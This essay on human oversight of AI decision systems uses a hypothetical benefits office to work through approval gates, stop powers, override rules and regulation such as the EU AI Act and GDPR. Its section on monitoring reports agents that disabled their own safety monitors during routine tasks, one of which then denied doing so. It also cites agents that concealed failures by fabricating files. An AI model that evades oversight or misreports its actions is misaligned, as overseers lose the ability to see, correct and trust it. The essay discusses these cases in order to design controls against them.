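Adding agents makes reviewer fatigue worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term *oversight saturation* for agents acting faster than people can review them, and warns that it can begin long before any visible failure. Ten agents like the one at the benefits office would produce 100 requests a day, enough work for three reviewers. The office's cap on cases per shift should therefore cover requests from all its agents combined, and agents should wait once the approver reaches the cap.

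An approval can also cover several actions if it has firm limits. In another of IMDA's case studies, a human resources director authorises a payroll agent for one monthly cycle at a time, and specifies which records it may use and the most it may transfer. Hardware blocks anything outside those limits. Open-ended approvals are riskier. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, lets a user permanently approve a type of command for a project, though it can prompt the user again if a later command looks suspicious. When an agent needs approval to stop payments, the benefits office should approve one action on one claim at a time, and cancel the approval if the claimant sends new evidence before the agent acts.

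### What the approver has to see

An approval gate lets the approver decide whether an action goes ahead, but the approver has to rely on the request to understand it. A badly written request can make a serious action look routine.

| The approver needs | A poor request | A better request |
|---|---|---|
| The exact action | "Update payment status" | "Stop the €640 payment due on Friday" |
| Its effects | "The claimant will be notified" | "The claimant will receive no money on Friday and will get a letter on Monday" |
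| Whether the office can undo it | "Reversible" | "The office can restart the payment until 3 p.m. on Thursday; after that it will arrive five days late" |
| Evidence from outside the agent | The agent's summary of the employer's letter | The letter itself, with the agent's own edits to the claim marked |

The last row matters most because if an agent misreads a letter, even an honest summary will repeat the mistake, and an approver who relies on that summary cannot find it. Some summaries are also misleading. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by substituting sources or fabricating files, and IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. The approval software should build its description from the command the agent is about to run and fetch documents directly from the office's files.

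IMDA wants requests to be short because an approver will probably not read pages of raw logs. CodeBuddy addresses this by explaining complex commands in plain language. In IMDA's example, the command backs up a database, and the approver learns from the explanation where the copy will go and that the original won't change. This helps but leaves out who will be able to open the copy. A short explanation is safe only if the approver can see the command next to it and knows which questions to ask.

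Approvers also need more choices than yes and no. IMDA suggests letting them edit an agent's plan before it starts, and requiring them to give a written reason whenever they approve or reject a high-risk action.

If nobody answers a request for approval, the agent should not act. Waiting can still cause harm. A delay in stopping a payment costs the office some money, which it may be able to recover, but a delay in sending a decision that awards money falls on the claimant. The office should name a second approver and set a deadline after which unanswered requests go to that person.

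### The Singapore framework and the World Economic Forum's profile

Singapore launched its framework for agentic AI in January 2026, and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Under the framework, organisations should limit risks from the start, make people accountable, apply technical controls and prepare users. It recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as an agent choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal. Users can also set their own limits, such as on purchases above a certain amount.

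The Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP) is a form for authorising one agent in one workflow. It comes from the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini. Its seven sections cover the agent's identity and scope, its operating context, its authority, the controls that enforce its limits, test evidence, monitoring and incidents, and sign-offs. The organisation using the form classes every action as permitted, conditional or prohibited. It also keeps a register of "consequential events", which are those with significant legal, financial, safety or similar effects.

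At the benefits office, the register entry for stopping a payment might record that the claimant loses income, that staff can reverse the action until Thursday afternoon, that a caseworker must approve it, and that the request goes to a team leader after two hours.

| | Singapore's framework | The Forum's profile |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | General guidance with company case studies | An authorisation record for one agent in one workflow |
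| How it treats actions | Describes the kinds that should need approval | Requires a class for every action and an approver for each consequential event |
| Strongest on | What a request should contain, and what to do if no approver is available | Who is responsible, and when the authorisation needs renewing |
| How an agent gains authority | Gradual rollout and a review of changes | New test evidence and fresh sign-offs |

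The profile also limits an agent acting at another's request to actions that both have permission to take. If the benefits agent may not send letters, it can't have a second agent send them, even if the second agent has that permission. The World Economic Forum accepts that some checkpoints can be fixed software rules instead of people. A fixed rule works for a spending cap, but not for deciding whether a claimant's evidence justifies stopping a payment.

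The office could use the two documents together, with the Forum's register to record its rules and Singapore's guidance to design the requests. Both warn that frequent approvals can become routine, but neither gives a threshold. The Forum drew on workshops and interviews, and Singapore on companies' accounts of their own practice, so there is little evidence yet that either approach reduces errors. Wang (2026), who helped to develop the ACAP, argues in *The missing layer of AI governance is the human one* that such frameworks define what an agent may do but weren't designed to help a person decide whether to trust it in a particular case.

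### Changes to monitoring

Action classes based on reversibility and cost can miss a dangerous kind of action, an agent's interference with its own monitoring. On 20 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had disabled or weakened systems meant to catch misbehaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agents did this while carrying out other tasks.

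Some OpenAI agents appear to have taken routine instructions as permission to disable their safety monitors. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), one agent, told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. Three days later, another removed its monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. It did not know whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tending to evade monitoring.

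A handful of cases can't show how often agents do this, but the office can write a rule without knowing the frequency or the motive. Under either explanation, the agent reduced what people could see, and nobody had agreed to that particular change.

Under the office's four classes, switching off an alert could easily pass as one of the 50 reversible edits. It costs nothing, exposes no claimant's data, and a technician can reverse it in a minute. But switching the alert back on doesn't recover the warnings that it failed to send in the meantime. The logged class also depends on the log, so an agent that can weaken the log can turn every logged action into an unchecked one. Changes to monitoring therefore need a rule of their own:

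*No agent may reduce what the office can observe about any AI system unless a named person has approved that specific change.*

"Reduce what the office can observe" is deliberately broad, because a rule against disabling monitors might not cover an agent that copies a program without its monitor or launches a new program without one. "That specific change" means an instruction to fix the tests, keep the chat channel quiet or finish by Friday never counts as approval. The named person should not be the one waiting for the agent to finish, since that person has a reason to approve.

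The office should enforce the rule with access controls, so that the agent's account can't alter monitoring and the approver has to make the change. Each approval should state which monitor it affects, why the change is needed, and when the monitor must be running again. Once the monitor is back on, a technician should trigger a test alert and check that it arrives, rather than rely on the agent's assurance.

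## What overseers may do and who may stop the system

A reviewer who finds a wrong recommendation needs the power to change it. If the same mistake appears in ten files, the reviewer also needs a way to stop the system from repeating it. An oversight policy should therefore list the interventions each overseer may make, whose consent they need, what happens to cases in progress, and who decides when the system may run normally again.

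### Seven interventions

The mildest intervention is to ask for information, for example by writing to a claimant's employer before deciding. A reviewer can also delay an output without changing it, override it with a different one, or return the case to manual handling, where a caseworker decides it from scratch.

The other three affect many cases at once. A restriction narrows what the system may do, for instance by barring it from handling claims by self-employed people. A suspension stops all or part of the system temporarily, and withdrawal ends its use permanently.

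The benefits office could adopt the rules below. The director in the table is the one who signs exemptions.

| Intervention | Who may order it | How fast | Whose consent | Pending claims | Who may end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for information | Any reviewer | The same day | None | The claim waits for up to ten working days | The reviewer |
| Delay | Any reviewer | At once | None for one day; a team leader's for longer | The letter stays unsent | The reviewer or a team leader |
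| Override | Any reviewer | During the review | A second reviewer's, to turn an approval into a refusal | Only that claim changes | A team leader, who must give a written reason |
| Return to manual handling | Any reviewer | At once | None | A caseworker decides without seeing the recommendation | Nobody; the caseworker keeps the claim |
| Restrict a use | A team leader | Within an hour | None, but the director hears the same day | Caseworkers decide the affected claims | The director, after a test on old claims of that type |
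| Suspend | Any reviewer | Within five minutes | None, but the director must confirm, narrow or lift it within two hours | Unsent decisions wait, approved payments continue, and caseworkers take urgent claims first | The director |
| Withdraw | The director | On a date the director sets | The chief executive's | Caseworkers decide every claim | Nobody; the office must approve the system as if it were new |

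A reviewer can suspend the whole system but can't restrict it, because a restriction may last for months and whoever orders it has to work out which claims the fault affects. A suspension is an emergency measure. The reviewer needs only a reasonable suspicion to order one, and someone more senior looks at the evidence within two hours.

Restarting the system should be harder than stopping it. If the director finds a plausible fault, the system should stay off until it has passed a test on claims with known answers. The head of the claims service shouldn't decide whether to restart it, because their backlog grows every day the system is off.

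The table covers pending claims, but a fault has usually affected some people before anyone notices it. After a suspension, the office should also recheck the decisions it sent out since the system last worked properly, starting with refusals. If nobody can tell when the fault began, it is sensible to recheck decisions sent out since the last model update.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for these powers between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply a high-risk system that lets overseers reject an output, choose not to use the system in a particular situation, and bring it to a halt "in a safe state". The provider must do this "as appropriate and proportionate", so an overseer won't necessarily have all three powers.

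A system that only makes recommendations is usually safe to stop, because a claim without a recommendation waits. But an agent may be halfway through a task when it is stopped. If the benefits agent has stopped a payment but hasn't yet sent the letter explaining why, halting it leaves the claimant with no money and no explanation. The office should have its supplier build the agent so that, before it halts, it completes or undoes such pairs of actions and lists any unfinished work for a caseworker.

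The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers may organise their staff as they choose, so the Act does not specify whether a reviewer or a director stops the system.

Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend a system if it has reason to think the system may present a risk (broadly, to health, safety or fundamental rights) even when staff follow the instructions. The deployer must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

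The word "may" sets a low threshold, and a reviewer will often be the first to have a reason for concern but probably won't know whom to notify. The director who is told of a suspension should therefore decide the same day whether the office has to report it.

The Act requires two people to check an output only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. This requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

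The benefits office can likewise require its own second reviewers to assess cases "separately". A second reviewer who sees the first one's conclusion may adopt it instead of forming an independent one, so the software should hide that conclusion until the second reviewer has recorded their own. The office has time to arrange this because the Act's high-risk duties apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

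### When a person's involvement counts

Data protection law uses a different test, *meaningful human involvement*, which is met if a person really took part in a decision and could have changed it. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. European regulators' guidance from 2017 required human involvement to be more than "a token review".

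In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid Article 22 through the kind of nominal sign-off that Green described. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to lenders. The Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court relied on the German court's account that a poor score almost always led lenders to refuse a loan.

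The ruling affects any organisation that buys scores from another. If the benefits office bought fraud scores from another agency and refused nearly everyone above a certain level, the scoring could count as the decision, even though a caseworker signed each letter. But the Court set no percentage for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement can't settle the matter, because reviewers might have checked each file and agreed, or followed the recommendation without checking. With the detection and false-override rates used earlier, the office's reviewers would accept about 134 of the 150 refusals a day, or 89%.

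Two Dutch rulings on Uber show the importance of evidence about what reviewers did. Uber had used software to detect possible fraud and then deactivated drivers' accounts. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling, reports that the judge accepted that a person was involved because two employees of Uber's risk team had to agree on each deactivation.

The earlier ruling had accepted two signatures as enough, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal wanted proof that the people signing had done some work. Uber said that members of its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court found that Uber had not shown this work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". Nobody had spoken to the drivers. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a temporary block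 before deciding whether to make it permanent.

Uber's automated deactivations later led to one of the largest fines under the GDPR. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, reports that the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August over a "complete absence of human intervention". The fine covered temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings. According to Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026), Uber denies that it automated permanent deactivations and plans to appeal.

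Rules on delay should take account of the Dutch authority's treatment of temporary blocks. A reviewer who holds back a refusal letter protects the claimant, but software that freezes a payment until a reviewer is free temporarily deprives the claimant of money and may already have made a significant decision without a person. The benefits office should require a person's consent before any such freeze, as it does for its agent.

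### The UK and California

The UK loosened its rules on automated decisions on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22. The new articles allow significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, with stricter conditions for sensitive information such as health data. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

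The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) interprets that phrase for "automated decision-making", or ADM. The ICO expects the person to take account of the relevant data for every decision. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, and neither does ad hoc spot-checking, because some decisions would go unchecked. The organisation should also record how the person took part. In the ICO's example of adequate involvement, an HR manager reviews clocking-in data before deciding to warn an employee about lateness.

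This guidance still seems to be a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, but the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, calls the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming".

The benefits office's triggers leave 722 of the day's 1,000 decisions without a reviewer. If the office were in the UK, all 722 would be automated decisions, because the draft treats approving a benefit as a significant decision, just like refusing one. The random sample would help the office find faults, but the approvals outside it would still be automated decisions. The office could lawfully carry on, but it would have to tell those claimants about the decisions and let them make representations, contest the result and ask for a person to review it. In the EU, it would need one of Article 22's exceptions, most likely a law that authorises the decisions.

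A solely automated decision remains solely automated even if a person later reviews it on request, however thorough the review. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls such a review *human intervention* and reserves *human involvement* for a person's part in making the original decision.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) in September. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) reports that the committee wants more than the mere presence of a person, and that the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and the practical power to act in the time available.

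The committee can only advise the government. Its standard is hard to meet because a reviewer who sees the system's recommendation before reading the file will struggle to show that it had no influence. The benefits office could meet the standard more easily by having reviewers record a provisional answer before the software shows them the system's recommendation.

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology, which take effect for businesses on 1 January 2027, define human involvement by three requirements. The person must know how to interpret and use the output, must review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The ICO's hiring manager, who was trained to review every score but only glanced at candidates rated red, might meet the first and third requirements but would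 fail the second.

### Why people leave their powers unused

In 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams in England, the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to help set students' grades. Ofqual's external advisory group could only comment on the algorithm. Ofqual abandoned the algorithm's A-level grades that August, within days of their release, after students protested. By then, some students had lost university offers.

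The benefits office could require its director to answer any written objection from its advisers before the system launches or restarts, and to publish the answer. That would prevent anyone from quietly ignoring the advisers, though they still couldn't stop the system by themselves. Giving every advisory group a veto would be excessive, since its members don't have to run the service.

Reviewers may be afraid to override a system even when they have real authority to do so. In 2019 the ICO advised that they should be confident their employer won't penalise them for it, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The ICO also wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they assessed its outputs.

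Reviewers' fear of intervening is reasonable, because they are blamed more for some mistakes than for others. They can blame the system if they let a wrong refusal through, but have nobody else to blame if they wrongly override it. Someone who suspends the system for a day without good reason will probably get complaints from every colleague with a backlog. If managers judge reviewers by outcomes, it is safest for them to agree with the system and not raise concerns.

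Adding a second overseer can make oversight worse by spreading responsibility, since each overseer may leave action to the other. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their template to a hiring system with two formally designated overseers. They identified it by documenting roles and decision thresholds, not by observing it in practice.

Adding a second overseer could make an office less likely to respond to a warning. Suppose one overseer working alone would act on a warning 80% of the time, but when there are two, each expects the other to act and so acts only half the time. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.5², or 75%.

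### Stopping without reprisal

The EDPS checklist recommends a formal mechanism for "stop-the-line" authority, which lets operators pause or halt the entire system without risk of reprisal when they suspect a systemic problem. The phrase comes from car factories, where a worker who spots a defect can halt the assembly line. The checklist also recommends including the power to override in the operator's task description, so that using it is clearly part of the job.

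Experience in offshore drilling suggests that a written promise isn't enough. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig in the Gulf of Mexico, had the authority to stop a job they thought unsafe. Lloyd's Register surveyed workers for the rig's owner, Transocean, in the weeks before the explosion that killed eleven people in April 2010, and found that many feared reprisals if they reported mistakes.

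The survey can't show that fear kept anyone from stopping work that day. The crew had also misread a pressure test that should have warned them, and people don't use their power to stop work if they don't recognise the danger. An office that wants its reviewers to stop a faulty system therefore has to teach them to recognise systemic faults as well as protect them.

US offshore rules now require operators to give everyone on a facility the authority to stop work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Operators must also identify one person with ultimate authority, who decides when work may resume. The benefits office's table divides the powers the same way. This design is sensible, but the fact that regulators adopted it after a disaster isn't evidence that it prevents disasters.

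The office can make its promise more credible by defining what counts as a reprisal. Dismissal should count, but so should lost bonuses, worse shifts and poor appraisals. Time spent on a suspension should not reduce a reviewer's measured output. The policy should protect anyone who had a reasonable suspicion at the time, even if the system turned out to be working. It should not protect someone who stops the system to get an afternoon off, but someone other than the reviewer's manager should decide whether that happened. The EDPS also wants failures to lead to a systemic review of what went wrong and why, rather than a search for a scapegoat.

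Two overseers may each wait for the other to act, so the policy should name one person who must respond to each kind of warning. At the benefits office, for example, the team leader on duty could be responsible for acting on the weekly error report, and a named deputy could take over if the team leader hasn't responded by noon. Everyone else may still act, but the office will know who was responsible if nobody does.

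The EDPS checklist also calls for a documented tie-breaker for disagreements between overseers, or between an overseer and a system that reports high confidence, with escalation to senior management where necessary. It doesn't prescribe how to break the tie. Counting the system's recommendation as a third vote would be a bad method, because when two reviewers disagree on whether to approve or refuse a claim, one of them already agrees with the system, so its recommendation would always decide the outcome.

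A named team leader should instead read the file, without seeing the recommendation or knowing who held which view, and decide the same day. The office sends no refusal until then. If the reviewers disagree only about the amount, the office could pay the undisputed part at once so that the claimant doesn't go without money in the meantime.

### How AI developers divide the responsibility

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models includes a commitment on who inside a company manages systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that Measure 8.1 requires a provider to define and allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance.

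A risk owner manages the risk, and others support and monitor that work. People responsible for assurance check whether the arrangements are adequate, and those responsible for oversight supervise the whole process. The provider must describe how it allocates these responsibilities in its safety and security framework. Measure 8.2 requires the provider to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and Measure 8.3 requires it to promote a healthy risk culture.

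The benefits office isn't bound by the code, but it could divide the work in a similar way:

| Responsibility | Who could hold it at the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Oversight | The board |
| Ownership | The head of the claims service |
| Support and monitoring | The data team and the team leaders |
| Assurance | The internal auditors |

The main benefit is that the head of claims, who needs the system to keep running, doesn't also certify that it is safe. The organisation also needs the authority table, because it could fill all four roles and still have nobody who is allowed to switch off a model on a Saturday night.

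### The case against wide stopping powers

According to Gaube and colleagues, whether an intervention is feasible depends partly on its cost and on the harm that a mistaken one could do. Both can be large. Suppose a reviewer suspends the claims system for a day because of a fault that doesn't exist. Only the eight reviewers can decide claims by hand, and each claim takes 30 minutes. In their combined 48 working hours they decide 96 claims, while 904 people wait.

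The delay continues after the system restarts. At the usual rate, the 904 claims produce about 251 extra reviews. The reviewers can handle 288 cases a day and already receive 278, so they can clear only ten extra cases a day. Unless it paid for overtime, the office would need about 25 working days to recover from a one-day suspension. Some of the people waiting would be owed money for rent or food.

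Even so, a stop can be worthwhile when it will probably turn out to be a false alarm. Let *q* be the chance that the suspected fault is real, *L* the harm that a real fault would do in a day, and *S* the cost of stopping for that day. Stopping is worth it if *qL* is greater than *S*, or:

*q* > *S*/*L*

Suppose each day's delay costs €20 per claim, and a real fault would send out 20 extra wrong refusals a day, even after review, each costing €3,000. *L* is then €60,000. Both kinds of stop below would prevent that harm if the office finds the fault before releasing any letters.

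| What the reviewer stops | Claims delayed | Cost of one day (*S*) | Worth stopping if the chance of a real fault is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole system | 904 | About €18,000 | 30% |
| Refusals only | 150 | €3,000 | 5% |

At the 30% threshold, seven out of ten suspensions would be unnecessary, and the office would still break even. If managers treated each of those seven as a blunder, reviewers would soon wait until they were certain before ordering a suspension. The €20 figure is a guess and is probably too low once the backlog lasts for weeks. At €60 per claim, the threshold for a full stop would rise to 90%, and reviewers should hardly ever order one.

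The drawbacks of a full suspension are therefore a stronger reason to allow smaller stops than to let fewer people stop the system. The office should give reviewers a separate button that holds refusals while approvals continue, and train them to choose the narrowest stop that contains the fault. If the only button shuts down everything, a conscientious reviewer who sees a 10% chance of a fault will hesitate to press it, even though holding the refusals would be right.

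In some workplaces, stopping an AI system can be more dangerous than letting it run with a fault. If a hospital relies on software to prioritize urgent scans, switching it off could delay treatment for someone with a bleed. Before launch, the hospital has to decide what replaces the tool during a suspension and check that staff can still work without it. If there is no workable replacement, the tool's stop button is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

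Frequent false alarms also make people less careful. A director who has lifted six suspensions in a month may lift the seventh without checking it properly. Taking away reviewers' power to stop the system would prevent this, but it would also prevent justified suspensions. The office could instead have the director send all the reviewers a short explanation after each false alarm of why the system was working correctly. If reviewers keep stopping it for the same harmless reason, they probably need better information about what it is doing.

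## When a reviewer should overrule the system

Studies of professionals have found that reviewers with the power to override a system sometimes correct its errors, but sometimes make good recommendations worse or favour some people over others. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a paper on college admissions, cites research by Sele and Chugunova showing that human monitors are also less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. An oversight policy should therefore specify what justifies an override as well as who may make one.

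### Overrides that corrected errors

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on the risk that a child will be taken into care or reported again. The county later discovered that a fault had put wrong data into the tool, so some of the scores shown to screeners were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and checked whether the screeners had followed the wrong ones.

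Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. The tool also flagged the highest-risk families for mandatory investigation, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to refuse one. They investigated 66% of all flagged families and 57% of those flagged by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners could still look up the correct records and had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, but they could not test either explanation. They counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the tool would have produced with the right data, so a "wrong" score was not necessarily wrong about the child. Screeners still investigated more than half of the families flagged by mistake.

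A more recent trial gives stronger evidence that people can use a score well without deferring to it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) randomly varied whether child-protection teams of about five people in another American county could see a risk score for a reported family. The teams remained free to decide. Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, although the teams didn't investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. The teams' notes suggest that the score left them more time to discuss things it didn't cover, such as recent changes in the family.

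Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the score alone would have. This estimate comes from a simulation, because the law and practical constraints ruled out a trial in which the algorithm decided by itself.

People may also have information about the work that a system lacks. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly assigned analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency to receive their cases from either a manager or an algorithm. The algorithm reduced the share of cases finished on time by five percentage points, because managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts.

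### Overrides that made decisions worse

Bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city see an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 of these judges and 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020. The judges overrode 18% of its recommendations, including more than half of the recommendations to detain.

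A lenient judge will see more released defendants miss court or be arrested again, even if the judge is good at predicting who will. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They could not observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but they could estimate it because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random.

One study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes the evidence about why they succeeded as suggestive, because 62 judges is a small sample.

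*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) found a similar problem among hiring managers at 15 firms that used an online test to rate applicants for low-skilled service jobs green, yellow or red. The 445 managers could ignore the ratings, for example by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available, and on average they made 22% of the exceptions open to them. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed in the job for 6 to 7% less time. The researchers found no sign that these employees were more productive while they stayed.

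Hoffman and colleagues had no data on job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been cases where the higher-rated "green" applicant turned the job down. But when managers passed over green applicants and hired them later, those applicants stayed about 14% longer than the lower-rated "reds" hired ahead of them.

These studies concern fairly simple scoring tools from the 2010s. A newer study from Sweden found much the same, even though the algorithm was weak. Sweden's employment service predicts which job seekers will struggle to find work and recommends support programmes for them. Its algorithm classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) studied 892 caseworkers who used it in 2022 and found that only 20% were better than the algorithm at directing support to those most at risk. Some caseworkers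 may instead have been trying to help the people who would benefit most, but overrides also reduced employment.

### Overrides that follow the reviewer's preferences

The Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending also shows how reviewers' own preferences affect their choices (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, January 2025). In the experiment, 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany each chose from 12 pairs of applicants. Some worked alone, while others saw grades from either a "generic" AI system that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, or a "fair" one that ignored both.

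The professionals who worked alone favoured women and Germans. Those who used the generic system discriminated against women instead, so their oversight did not stop the system's bias from affecting their choices. The fair system removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias, partly because people overrode it in favour of the applicants they already preferred.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, reports that people chose an applicant only about 55% of the time even when the system graded that applicant two levels higher. Most would have earned more by always following the system. Choosing between strangers online differs greatly from hiring a colleague, so these rates may not apply to real offices. Still, the experiment shows that a low rate of agreement doesn't mean reviewers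 are catching errors.

### What separates good overrides from bad ones

The good and bad judges in the bail study overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the good judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the bad judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. An override therefore needs information that is both new to the system and relevant to the decision.

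Feedback can mislead when it comes from one memorable case. The worse judges became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence. Reviewers at a benefits office hear about wrong refusals when claimants appeal, but may never hear about wrong approvals. The office should tell them how their overrides turned out across many claims, including those nobody appealed. The professionals in the European experiment complained that they got no feedback on whether decisions were right.

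Angelova and colleagues found that years of experience did not distinguish the better judges from the others, though the better judges were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. An office also can't easily identify its best reviewers from their daily work. With about 600 cases per judge, the researchers could estimate what share of judges were good but generally could not reliably identify them.

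Reviewers should also override consistently, so that two claimants with the same relevant facts get the same answer. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) examined how caseworkers in St. Louis departed from the usual rule for assigning homeless households to shelters or transitional housing. The caseworkers departed from it most often on Mondays and early in the financial year. Staffing and intake schedules could explain this, but an office that sees such a pattern should check whether a claimant's chances depend on the day.

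### Permitted grounds

Gaube and colleagues say that overseers should intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Professional judgement needs some limits, because almost any override can be described that way. For the benefits office, the permitted grounds could be:

| Ground | What the reviewer must identify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system lacked or misread evidence | The document and the fact it shows | The system read two months' pay as one month's |
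| The system misapplied a rule | The rule and the fact it applies to | The system counted a child's income that the rules exclude |
| The law leaves the question to a person | The legal provision and the claimant's circumstances | A claimant describes hardship that no document proves |
| Another relevant fact | The fact, and why it matters under the benefit rules | A flood destroyed the claimant's records |

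The last row is there because nobody can foresee every case. Reviewers should report each time they use it so that the office can add common cases to the list.

General distrust of the system is not a reason to overrule it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers explained disagreements with a score by saying the algorithm overemphasized historical data. That may be true, but it applies to every family with a long record, so it can't explain why the score is wrong for a particular one. If reviewers keep raising the same complaint, the office should investigate the system.

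### Three rules for overrides

The office could let reviewers override whenever they disagree, require a listed ground and a written reason, or require a second reviewer to confirm every override. With the detection and false-override rates used earlier, its reviewers make about 30 overrides a day, of which 20 correct an error and ten spoil a good recommendation. The rules compare as follows, if a written reason or a second review takes ten minutes:

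| Rule | Extra work a day | Whom it favours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free discretion | None | Claimants whom reviewers find sympathetic | Reviewers can act on bias or a hunch |
| Listed grounds with a reason | 5 hours | Claimants with good documents | Reviewers may agree just to avoid the writing |
| A second reviewer for every override | 5 hours | Whoever benefits from the system's recommendation | Good corrections fail if the second reviewer misses the error |

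Free discretion worked well for the child-protection teams, but they discussed each case as a group. A reviewer working alone has nobody to question a weak argument.

Suppose a second reviewer judges each case independently and is as accurate as the first. The second reviewer then confirms 70% of the 20 good overrides and 4% of the 10 bad ones. That leaves 14 good overrides and almost no bad ones, so the office makes about 26 wrong decisions a day instead of 30. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a confusing file is likely to mislead both reviewers.

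The total also doesn't show that a second review harms applicants who were wrongly refused. A single reviewer corrects about ten and a half of the day's 15 wrong refusals, but only about seven of those corrections survive a second review. At €3,000 for each wrong refusal, the lost corrections cost about €9,500. The second review also prevents about five wrong approvals, but at €900 each, this saves only about €4,700. It is therefore better to require a second reviewer only for changes from approval to refusal, as in the office's authority table. That means about 14 second reviews a day, or a little over two hours' work.

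A cap on overrides would be worse than any of these rules. Pokharel and colleagues model a caseworker who has a fixed number of overrides and should use one only if the gain exceeds the value of saving it. Suppose a reviewer has one override left and two cases to go. If the second case has a 50% chance of needing an override worth €900 on average, saving the override is worth €450. By this rule, the reviewer should leave a €400 error in the first case uncorrected. Saving overrides makes sense when each one uses up a scarce housing place, but one person's right to a benefit doesn't depend on how many other claims the office has corrected.

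### Why reasons only for disagreement discourage it

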